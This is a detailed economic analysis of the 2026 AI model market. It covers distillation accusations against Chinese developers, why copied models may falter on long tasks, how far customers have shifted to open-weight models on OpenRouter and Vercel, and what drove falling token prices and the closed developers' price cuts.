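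In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies and described distillation as the "core" of their AI strategy. The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excluded the cost of distilled data.

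These agencies have intelligence that the public doesn't, but the government also has an interest in protecting American companies and explaining why its chip controls haven't stopped Chinese ones. Some details in their account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two came out in August and September 2025, after both the original R1 and its May update, so they could only have contributed to later versions of V3. Fable 5 came out only about six weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so it could have influenced the last stages of K3's training, but probably not the long first stage.

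A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to the official, who added that Washington saw large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These two sources are not neutral either, since the companies would prefer credit for their own work.

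Distillation isn't itself illegal, though it can breach OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. American developers have done it too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Interconnected objected to people blaming the whole Chinese industry after Anthropic accused three companies.

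### Why copying may fail on long tasks

A developer can collect many examples of a stronger model doing a job well and still end up with a model that does it badly. Taboga explains this with a result from research on imitation. The copy, or student, learns what the stronger model, or teacher, did in the situations it reached. A mistake may put the student in a situation the teacher never reached, where it has no example to follow.

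Suppose each step of a task carries a probability ε that the student departs from the teacher's path, and that these departures are independent. Over T steps, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task by the same arithmetic. With ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one departure over 100 steps is 63%, so a student that copies a short answer almost perfectly could still go wrong on most long tasks.

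For example, a coding agent might edit the wrong file on step 30. If its teacher never made that mistake, the agent may treat the edit as correct and base the next 70 steps on it. Closed developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a student may be trained on the teacher's actions without the full reasoning behind them.

The student may still succeed after a departure, either by taking a different route that works just as well or by correcting its mistake. If it recovers from nine departures in ten, the chance of at least one unrecoverable departure in 100 steps falls from 63% to about 10%.

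Reinforcement learning can teach this kind of recovery, because the model practises on its own attempts and gets rewards when it succeeds, including after a mistake. A developer can start with distillation and then use reinforcement learning to make the model more reliable. A stronger model can still help at that stage by writing practice problems or grading the student's work. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The formula doesn't apply to such help, since the student isn't copying the teacher's steps.

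Lambert says Chinese laboratories' published research shows they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and another company's outputs can't replace those attempts. Followers can therefore overcome compounding errors, but they need chips to do it.

This fits the evidence that open-weight models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. It doesn't prove that distillation is responsible, because a model with less training of any kind would also make more mistakes, which would add up in the same way.

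### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

No study has estimated how much time a developer saves by training on a rival's outputs. A convincing estimate would require training the same model with and without those outputs and measuring how much longer the version without them took to reach the frontier. Outsiders can't run that comparison for Kimi K3 because they don't have its training data.

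Epoch AI comes closest, with a weak guess that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though not tenfold. Its evidence comes from models whose developers have described how they made them:

- DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. On a set of science questions, the resulting models matched others that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On a mathematics test, the saving was at least a hundredfold.
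- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller models do much worse on some tests.

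These examples measure different things (pre-training compute, tokens and parameters), and the savings vary a lot by subject. They also show that distillation works less well when the student model is very small. The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 scored 73% on a hard mathematics competition, close to the original's 80%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%.

In the rough formula for the lag, a threefold saving would put a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power about five months behind instead of ten. Researchers have measured a lag close to five months for open-weight models, but this is not evidence that the saving is threefold, because better engineering could produce the same result. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that Chinese developers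 have stayed close through distillation and gaps in the export controls, although it accepts that they have world-class talent.

On both views, followers could stay within about a year of the leaders even without access to the leaders' outputs, as long as their computing power keeps growing at a similar pace. The new chip rule makes that condition harder to meet. Losing both rented chips and distillation could push the lag past a year.

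## Whether buyers switch to open-weight models

Open-weight models can restrain the leaders only if customers are willing to use them instead. In 2025 few were, even when an open model scored better on tests and cost less. During 2026 open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter in tokens processed, but customers there still spend most of their money on closed models. Large companies, which buy most of their AI elsewhere, seem to have switched much less.

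### Few customers switched in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) matched daily figures on each model's tokens and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with the models' scores on well-known tests. (Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.) In this study, which Taboga cited, closed models handled about 80% of tokens despite costing much more than open ones, and took 96% of the revenue.

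Even after adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63–88% less than comparable closed ones, depending on how they adjusted. For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that cost about a tenth as much and scored higher on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%).

To estimate what customers were giving up, Nagle and Yue simulated a switch. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it. The average price fell by about 70%, and the average score rose by 14%. They then applied the median saving to the whole market, which they valued at $35.1 billion for 2025:

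$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion a year

This total is probably much too high. Nagle and Yue projected the size of the market from a Menlo Ventures estimate for the first half of 2025, but Menlo later put business spending on APIs at $12.5 billion for the full year. Applying the same percentage to that figure gives about $9 billion. They also assumed in the simulation that a model with a higher test score is at least as good at the customer's own work. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying may have had a good reason.

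Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.2 billion more a year in total. The increase would be small because open models had few users, many of whom could have moved to a cheap closed model, such as the small versions of Google's Gemini. In 2025, the leaders' own cheaper models were therefore already a fallback for many customers.

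Demirer and colleagues found much the same pattern in OpenRouter's figures for the whole of 2025. Open models' share of tokens rose until August, then fell, and stayed below 30% throughout. When Anthropic released a new version of its mid-priced Sonnet model, most of the new model's use came from customers of older Sonnets, and other developers lost little. Even customers of open models responded only mildly to prices. If one host cut a model's price by 10%, that host's tokens for the model rose by slightly more than 10% in the short run, even though other hosts sold the same model.

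Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud of which models each business used from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of businesses that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. But most of those businesses used a single model for over 90% of their work, which suggests they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among several models. Azure didn't offer Claude or Gemini at the time, so a business that used GPT on Azure and Claude elsewhere would have appeared to use only one model.

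### Tokens moved in 2026

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 19 January 2026, almost the same share as a year earlier. By the week of 20 July, their share had fallen to 23%.

Weekly tokens for the four developers' closed models almost tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion, while those for all other models grew more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. The four developers accounted for only 17% of OpenRouter's growth. Most of the change in share therefore came from new work, though some customers may have moved old work too. Taboga's figures overstate the shift to open weights, because "all other models" includes closed models from smaller developers.

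Open-weight models accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in early autumn, according to a direct count in Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. Walker is head of insights at OpenRouter, which benefits when customers shop among many models. About two thirds of the open-weight tokens went to Chinese models. Chinese models of all kinds had averaged only 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

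Chinese models gained further in October, mostly because of DeepSeek. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that its V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens in the second week of the month, 60% more than the week before. A newer version handled 65 trillion in the second-to-last week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The next week it handled 100 trillion, or 40% of OpenRouter's total, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*. It fell back to 86 trillion in early December (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*). Swings this large suggest that a few very big customers can move the totals.

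| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Top-ranked Chinese models | Top-ranked US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 172 | 50% | 11% | Global Times |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 53% | 9% | Yicai Global |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 66% | 6% | etnet |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 58% | 9% | 刘 |

News reports often use these figures to compare the United States and China, but the figures cover only the nine or ten most used models. In the last week of November, adding a tenth model to the list raised the American total from 13.9 trillion tokens to 18.3 trillion. In the most recent week, a third of all tokens went to models outside the top ten, so the American share could have been anywhere from 9% to 42%. Chinese models had more than half in any case. The Chinese total doesn't measure open-weight use, however, because it would include a Chinese model with private weights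 and leave out the open models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

The result also changes if we count requests instead of tokens. In the week to 6 December, the four leading American developers received 46.9% of requests and the four leading Chinese ones 43.9%. DeepSeek had 31% of requests but at least 42% of tokens, because its requests averaged about 40,000 tokens, compared with at most 24,000 for all other developers' requests.

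DeepSeek's high token count may come partly from agents, which Walker says used 131 trillion tokens a week by late September, compared with 18 trillion for human users. An agent sends the same material to the model again at every step. If it reads 20,000 tokens of code and takes 30 steps, it may send 600,000 tokens in total. Hosts can store the repeated text and usually charge much less for it. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than the work customers get done or the money they spend.

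Vercel's gateway, the other marketplace that regularly publishes figures, shows a similar rise. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and was 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the share reached a record 62% on 22 August.

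Vercel's figures also suggest that Google lost work to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* found that Google's share of tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled, and that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Anthropic still received 65% of spending that month, so DeepSeek's gains did little to reduce Anthropic's share of customers' budgets.

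### Dollars moved less

Closed models can lose most of the tokens and still take most of the money. Suppose prices had stayed at the averages Nagle and Yue found in the summer of 2025, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. With 23% of tokens, closed models' share of spending would be:

(23 × $1.86) ÷ (23 × $1.86 + 77 × $0.23) ≈ 71%

This is only an illustration, because it applies 2025 prices to Taboga's shares for July 2026 and counts every model as open except the four American developers' closed models.

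Measured spending gives a similar result. In Walker's figures, open-weight models account for about 60% of tokens but 26% of spending. The table compares this with other sources. The last column is the estimated ratio of the average price paid per closed-model token to the average price paid per open-model token, calculated from the token and spending shares.

| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
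|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 or more |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Almost 9% | 6 |
| Menlo Ventures, survey of US businesses | September 2026 | 19% (of usage) | 4% | 6 |
| Walker, OpenRouter | Early autumn 2026 | 60% | 26% | 4 |

Customers may buy tokens from closed models for harder work, and agents' repeated text lowers the average price of the models that agents use most. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that customers pay four or six times too much for closed models.

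Open models' share of spending has risen sharply on both marketplaces. On OpenRouter, it went from 4% to 26% in about a year. Walker reports 164 trillion tokens a week in late September at an average of 14 cents per million, or about $23 million a week. Closed models would have received about $17 million and open models $6 million. For the week of 14 September 2025, a year earlier, Nagle and Yue estimated $4.2 million for closed models and $142,000 for open ones, counting the ten largest developers.

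Spending on open models therefore grew about fortyfold, while spending on closed models grew fourfold. These growth rates are rough because Nagle and Yue calculated spending from list prices, while Walker used what customers paid. But they show that customers now spend significant sums on open models through OpenRouter, and that closed developers' sales there have still grown.

### How little of the market OpenRouter covers

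Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market in 2025, depending on what they compared it with. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) puts OpenRouter's share at about 2% of the world's monthly tokens. At $23 million a week, OpenRouter customers' spending over a quarter would be less than 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's rankings leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines.

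OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, often at young companies. Programming made up almost half of their tokens in late 2025, and role-play about 15%. Such customers tend to have engineers who can test a new model quickly.

OpenRouter is probably more useful for open models than for closed ones. A customer who wants DeepSeek can use it to choose among many hosts, but a customer who only wants Claude can go straight to Anthropic and avoid OpenRouter's fee. A startup that outgrows OpenRouter might move its Claude work elsewhere without using Claude any less. But OpenRouter also can't count the use of open models that companies run themselves. Nagle and Yue think its figures overstate open models' share on balance.

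Spending on OpenRouter can differ widely from spending in the rest of the market, as the split between Anthropic and OpenAI shows. At the start of 2026, Anthropic took about 80% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on the two companies' models, but by September the split was close to even. In Menlo's surveys of American businesses, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined API sales rose from 60% to 64%. OpenRouter's 26% figure for open models therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole market.

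#### Larger companies

Menlo estimates that open models receive 4% of American businesses' API spending, which is the best available figure. YipitData, which sells data on company spending, similarly found that large customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services still favoured expensive frontier models in early 2026, even though those services offered many other models. That finding predates most of the shift on OpenRouter, so we can't tell from it whether large companies have made the same shift since.

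In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running at least one open-weight model in a live product, according to Constellation Research. Open models already accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens by then, so a fairly small group of customers may have generated much of the volume.

Card payment data would not show much of this switching. Ramp, the corporate-card company, can see that a business pays Anthropic or OpenAI. But a business that runs DeepSeek's weights through Amazon pays Amazon, and one that uses its own servers may make no separate payment for AI. A business that moves half of its work from Claude to an open model still counts as an Anthropic customer.

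#### Downloads

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counts downloads, including those by companies that run the models themselves. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reported 968,000 downloads of Kimi K3 in August, soon after Moonshot published the weights. It also cited a figure from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, of more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models.

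These download counts can't be counts of users. If each K3 download had been a full copy, Hugging Face would have sent out about 1.5 million terabytes, mostly to people without the hardware to run the model. An automated system may download a small model thousands of times, while a host can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers. Derivatives, which are new models built from an existing one, are somewhat better evidence of use because someone had to adapt each one. Developers have built more than 200,000 from Qwen, but many probably have few or no users.

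Download counts cover the whole world, while Menlo surveys only American companies. Buyers elsewhere might be more willing to use Chinese models, especially where customers have less money and the government has no dispute with China. However, high download counts alone don't show that Chinese models have replaced closed ones there.

### Who moved and who stayed

The clearest named case of a complete switch is Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants. The Decoder reported that Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and that its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the change saved millions of dollars. Lindy had a strong reason to switch because it resells the model's output, so a cheaper model increases its profit on each customer.

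Other companies, such as Airbnb and Anysphere, use Chinese models for only part of their work. Anysphere's Cursor tool still offers customers closed models alongside the one it built from Kimi K2.5. Partial moves like these may be more typical than Lindy's.

A company with many models already connected to its software can move a single task to another model fairly easily. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, from spring 2026, high-volume applications used more than 30 models on average, far more than the Azure businesses that gave nearly all their work to one model a year earlier. Vercel sells a tool for using many models, so it attracts customers who want to do that, but those customers can switch quickly when a cheaper model is good enough.

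Nagle and Yue couldn't determine why most customers stayed with closed models in 2025. They suggest several possible reasons, including switching costs, trust in familiar brands, reluctance to use foreign models and not knowing about the alternatives. Lack of awareness probably matters less now that DeepSeek and Kimi are famous, but customers still have practical reasons to stay.

The savings from switching to an open-weight model can be smaller than the list prices suggest. Kimi K3 costs about half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Taboga reports that running the same set of tests cost only 29% less with K3. GLM-5.2 would have saved 79%, though it was a weaker model. A company also has to pay its engineers to test the new model and rewrite instructions tuned for the old one.

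Reliability also varies among hosts. Demirer and colleagues found that about 14% of hosts took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same open model. Walker found that, in samples of 60 million requests from early October 2026, 92.8% succeeded at the first host or developer OpenRouter tried. During one shortage of computing power, some of the worst-affected suppliers completed only 18% of attempts. OpenRouter can send a failed request elsewhere, but a company that buys directly from one host needs its own backup.

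Some customers worry about what happens to their data. Taboga notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, and that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. Customers can choose a host outside China, but American companies served only 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on Chinese models. Other hosts, which may include the Chinese developers, served the rest.

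Customers who leave a developer to save money can return if it cuts its prices. OpenAI cut prices for two smaller models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna almost 14-fold, while use of the larger Sol, which stayed at full price, barely changed. Most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other developers, and almost a third of the customers who tried one of the discounted models kept using it.

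## Whether open-weight models hold down prices

OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 seem to fit the prediction by supporters of open weights that closed developers would charge less because their customers could leave. But cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition with Anthropic would also lower prices. The trend also depends on which price is measured. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen steeply, while the list price of the best model has changed much less. The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens a model uses, and researchers disagree about how quickly that cost is falling.

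### The price of a fixed level of capability

Developers usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one. An index that follows each model's own price therefore misses most of the improvement, so economists adjust for quality.

The OECD scores each language model's quality as a weighted average of its results on common benchmarks, then combines this score with the model's API price per token. The resulting quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year. Prices fell sharply for every kind of use, including coding and agents.

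Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall using 21,024 posted prices. The method, called a hedonic index, fits an equation like this to the prices:

log(price) = month effect + b × capability

The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes over time. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index of individual models' own prices fell only 7% a year.

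Estimates that track the cheapest model at a given level of performance show much larger price falls. Zhu cites several, ranging from fivefold to nine-hundredfold a year. TechCentral.ie reports a Morningstar estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance dropped 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. Customers who don't keep switching to the cheapest model save less than these estimates suggest.

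Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 open and closed models on a single day in December 2025. Their regression predicted the logarithm of each model's input price from its benchmark score, whether its weights were open, whether it could reason at length and how much text it could read at once. The coefficient on open weights was −2.46, which means an open model cost about 91% less than a closed model with the same score and features (e^−2.46 ≈ 0.085). Controlling for each model's age and developer reduced the difference to about 85%.

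This gap shows how cheap the fallback is, but not how much it restrains closed developers. If customers had considered the models interchangeable, closed developers would have had to match the open price, and the gap would have closed. Inflated test scores may also explain some of the gap, because open models that do better on public tests than on private ones would look cheaper for their capability than they are. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of three methods.

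### Competition among hosts

Open models are cheap partly because the companies that host them undercut each other. In July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, the cheapest outside host sold DeepSeek's V4 Flash for $0.18 per million tokens, 36% below DeepSeek's own $0.28. Customers can't shop around like this for a closed model. Demirer and colleagues found that cloud companies charge almost exactly what the developer does, probably because their contracts require it.

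Hosts of open models also change their prices more often. Weighted by use, the chance that a price changed in a given week of 2025 was 10.5% for open models and 0.9% for closed ones.

Hosts of the same open model can charge different prices. For some models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as much as 1.7 times the average price. Faster hosts tended to charge more. A host can save money by storing the weights less precisely or accepting shorter inputs, so the cheapest offer may be a slightly worse product. Many open models have no competing hosts. In late 2025, 137 had only one host, while 14 had at least ten.

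### What a finished task costs

Customers pay by the token, but some models use far more tokens than others to fix a bug or finish a report. Artificial Analysis measures the difference by running models through the same suite of tests and adding up the cost. Taboga compared six models on sale in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the test suite |
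|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Running the suite on K3 saved less than its token prices suggest, because K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens would cost $1,950, or 80% of the bill.

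GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much as K3 and produced text more than five times as fast, so K3 was worth the extra money only for work that GLM-5.2 couldn't do reliably. Grok 4.5, which didn't have open weights, cost even less than GLM-5.2, so customers who wanted a cheap model didn't have to choose an open-weight one.

The cost of the suite includes wrong answers as well as right ones. If a customer can easily spot a failure and try again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

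cost of a finished task = cost of an attempt ÷ success rate

In July, a test task cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable 5, according to the Hindustan Times. If DeepSeek's model succeeded on 40% of attempts and Fable 5 on 90%, each completed task would cost $0.10 with DeepSeek and about $3.06 with Fable 5. But if an engineer had to check every answer, a few minutes of their time would cost more than the $2.96 saved.

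It is harder to tell how the cost of a finished task has changed. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that it has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data didn't establish a fall after adjusting for quality, but they are a weak test. They include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, and Zhu applied token counts measured once, in summer 2026, to earlier months. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so using AI may become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper.

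### List prices after Kimi K3

Closed developers cut many of their prices in the months after K3. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives a timeline of the changes from June to September. The table shows input and output prices per million tokens for four OpenAI and Anthropic product lines. The last column blends the two prices at three parts input to one part output, as Zhu does.

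| Product line | Price in summer 2026 | Price in late October 2026 | Change in combined price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 (Fable 5) | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | None |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 (Opus 5.5) | −20% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.1) | −64% |
| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 (GPT-5.6) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6) | −91% |

The best models didn't get cheaper on this measure. Fable's list price stayed the same, and in September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than Sol, at $10 and $50. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after Woolf compiled these prices. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60 in January 2025.

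Fable became cheaper for agents when Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. An agent that reads 10 million stored tokens and 200,000 new ones, and writes 100,000, would cost $17 to run with Fable 5 and $9.50 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%. Woolf estimates the saving at 70–75%, but it would be that large only if stored text made up nearly all of the bill, as well as nearly all of the tokens.

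Prices at both ends of the range fit the idea that a cheap fallback keeps them down. In June, Luna's combined price was 13 times DeepSeek V4 Flash's launch price, but by October it was only 14% higher. Fable, which had no open-weight equal on the hardest work, kept its list price.

The fallback argument explains the price of GPT-6.1 Sol less well, because it implies that a developer with a better model doesn't need to undercut a weaker one. Sol costs a third less than Moonshot charged for K3, even though Woolf found Sol about as good as Astra. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5, according to TechCentral.ie, but that only matches Sol's price. Unless other hosts were selling K3 much more cheaply than Moonshot, OpenAI probably had another reason to charge so little, such as competition with Anthropic.

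### Hardware, algorithms and rivals

Cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain the price cuts of 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rental prices rose during the year while token prices fell. A developer with older contracts might have avoided some of that increase. According to the Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI believed it had secured computing power far more cheaply than its rivals could now, which would help it in a price war.

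In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that better GPUs explained almost none of the fall in costs since 2020, and credited better software and model design instead. However, Du credited them with whatever part of the fall other factors didn't explain, so that part could also include things Du didn't measure, such as developers accepting lower profits.

Better algorithms clearly helped, but they don't seem to explain the largest cut. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company attributed its 80% cut to Luna's price on 30 July to greater efficiency. It said that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these were separate gains and applied equally to Luna, they would reduce its cost by about 30%:

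0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70

OpenAI mentioned other improvements too, but it had announced Luna only five weeks earlier. Its costs are unlikely to have fallen by 80% in that time, so either the original price included a large profit or the new one included very little.

Open models may have influenced that decision. OpenAI made the cut three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) named cheap Chinese models as a source of pressure. But K3 competed most directly with Sol, whose price OpenAI left unchanged that day. Luna competed more closely with DeepSeek's models, which had been available since April. According to Woolf, OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task implied that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

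OpenAI had also been considering drastic price cuts in June, before K3 came out, because it expected Anthropic to cut its prices. By then, customers were leaving for open models. Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, had moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to GLM and custom models. The Luna cut is therefore the best evidence that open models have pushed down a closed model's price, but we can't tell how much of the 80% cut they caused.

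The September cuts look more like competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of its predecessor, and Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5. A week later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of reading stored text to 5% of the input price, the same ratio as Anthropic's. Open models could still have played a role, since two closed developers may compete harder when customers have a third option.

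#### Earlier price falls

The causes of earlier price falls are just as hard to separate. Du found that the trend in prices changed most sharply in May 2024, and attributed this to competition, including from China. DeepSeek released V2 that month at $0.14 per million input tokens. But OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4, so we can't tell from the date alone which company started the faster decline. Du used only 60 prices for this test and searched for the date with the largest break. An ordinary significance test overstates the evidence for a break when the date is chosen this way.

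Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek R1 entered the data in February, but so did OpenAI's o3-mini. The new models Zhu names for September, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, are both closed. The index stayed roughly flat from January to July 2026, even though open models were gaining customers quickly on OpenRouter.

Zhu's index can't rule out that open models hold down the prices of closed ones. OpenAI might have priced its small models with DeepSeek in mind, and its prices might have risen in 2026 without DeepSeek. No published study seems to have isolated this effect. Open weights affect the prices of open models more directly, because a host could not sell V4 Flash for $0.18 if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

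### The price falls of autumn 2026

Ramp calculates the average price its business customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that this price peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48%, to about $0.63, by late October. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, reports that Ramp's figures showed a fall of just over 21% in six weeks during the autumn.

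This average can fall even if no developer cuts its prices. Suppose a company buys half its tokens from a model priced at $10 per million tokens and half from one priced at $1, for an average of $5.50. If it buys only 20% from the more expensive model, the average drops 49% to $2.80. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported a shift in this direction, with frontier models' share of tokens falling from 53% at their August peak to 45%. Some businesses had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The text that agents send repeatedly also lowers the average.

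Silicon Data, which tracks AI costs, has a broader index that includes open models. The index fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reports that the company has warned against treating the index as a price tag, because it moves when customers switch models as well as when prices change. Steve Hou, the company's head of research, thinks the fall came partly from customers moving to open models and partly from developers cutting prices.

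Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, disagreed, writing that open models didn't seem to be driving the changes, since only 6.4% of the businesses that spent money on AI used them. The true figure could be lower, because Ramp counts customers of services like OpenRouter, who may use only closed models. It could also be higher, because card data miss much of the use of open models.

A few businesses could still have a large effect on prices. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, Ramp found that 1% of companies supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most heavily were also slowing their spending the fastest. If a few of them threatened to move to open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason to cut prices for everyone. Ramp's adoption figure can't rule this out, because a company that gets a lower price by threatening to switch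 may never switch.

Customers kept most of the benefit of the lower prices. Their token use kept rising, but their spending grew only 1.5% across August and September and 1.65% in October, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Ramp's customers spent 13% less on Anthropic's tokens in September than in August.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows why the company is vulnerable to price cuts. Usage-based payments made up $13.1 billion, or about 80%, of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of its computing costs are fixed, and the company warned that slower growth could strain its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

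Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced models may become harder to tell apart and that the big cloud companies could favour their own models over Claude on price. Companies have to list possible risks in a prospectus, so these warnings aren't evidence that open models have already reduced Anthropic's prices.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to thezvi, or about $1.9 billion on revenue of $16.96 billion. If usage-based sales still made up 80% of revenue, a 10% price cut on those sales would reduce adjusted quarterly profit by about $1.4 billion, or almost three quarters, unless customers bought more or the company's costs fell.

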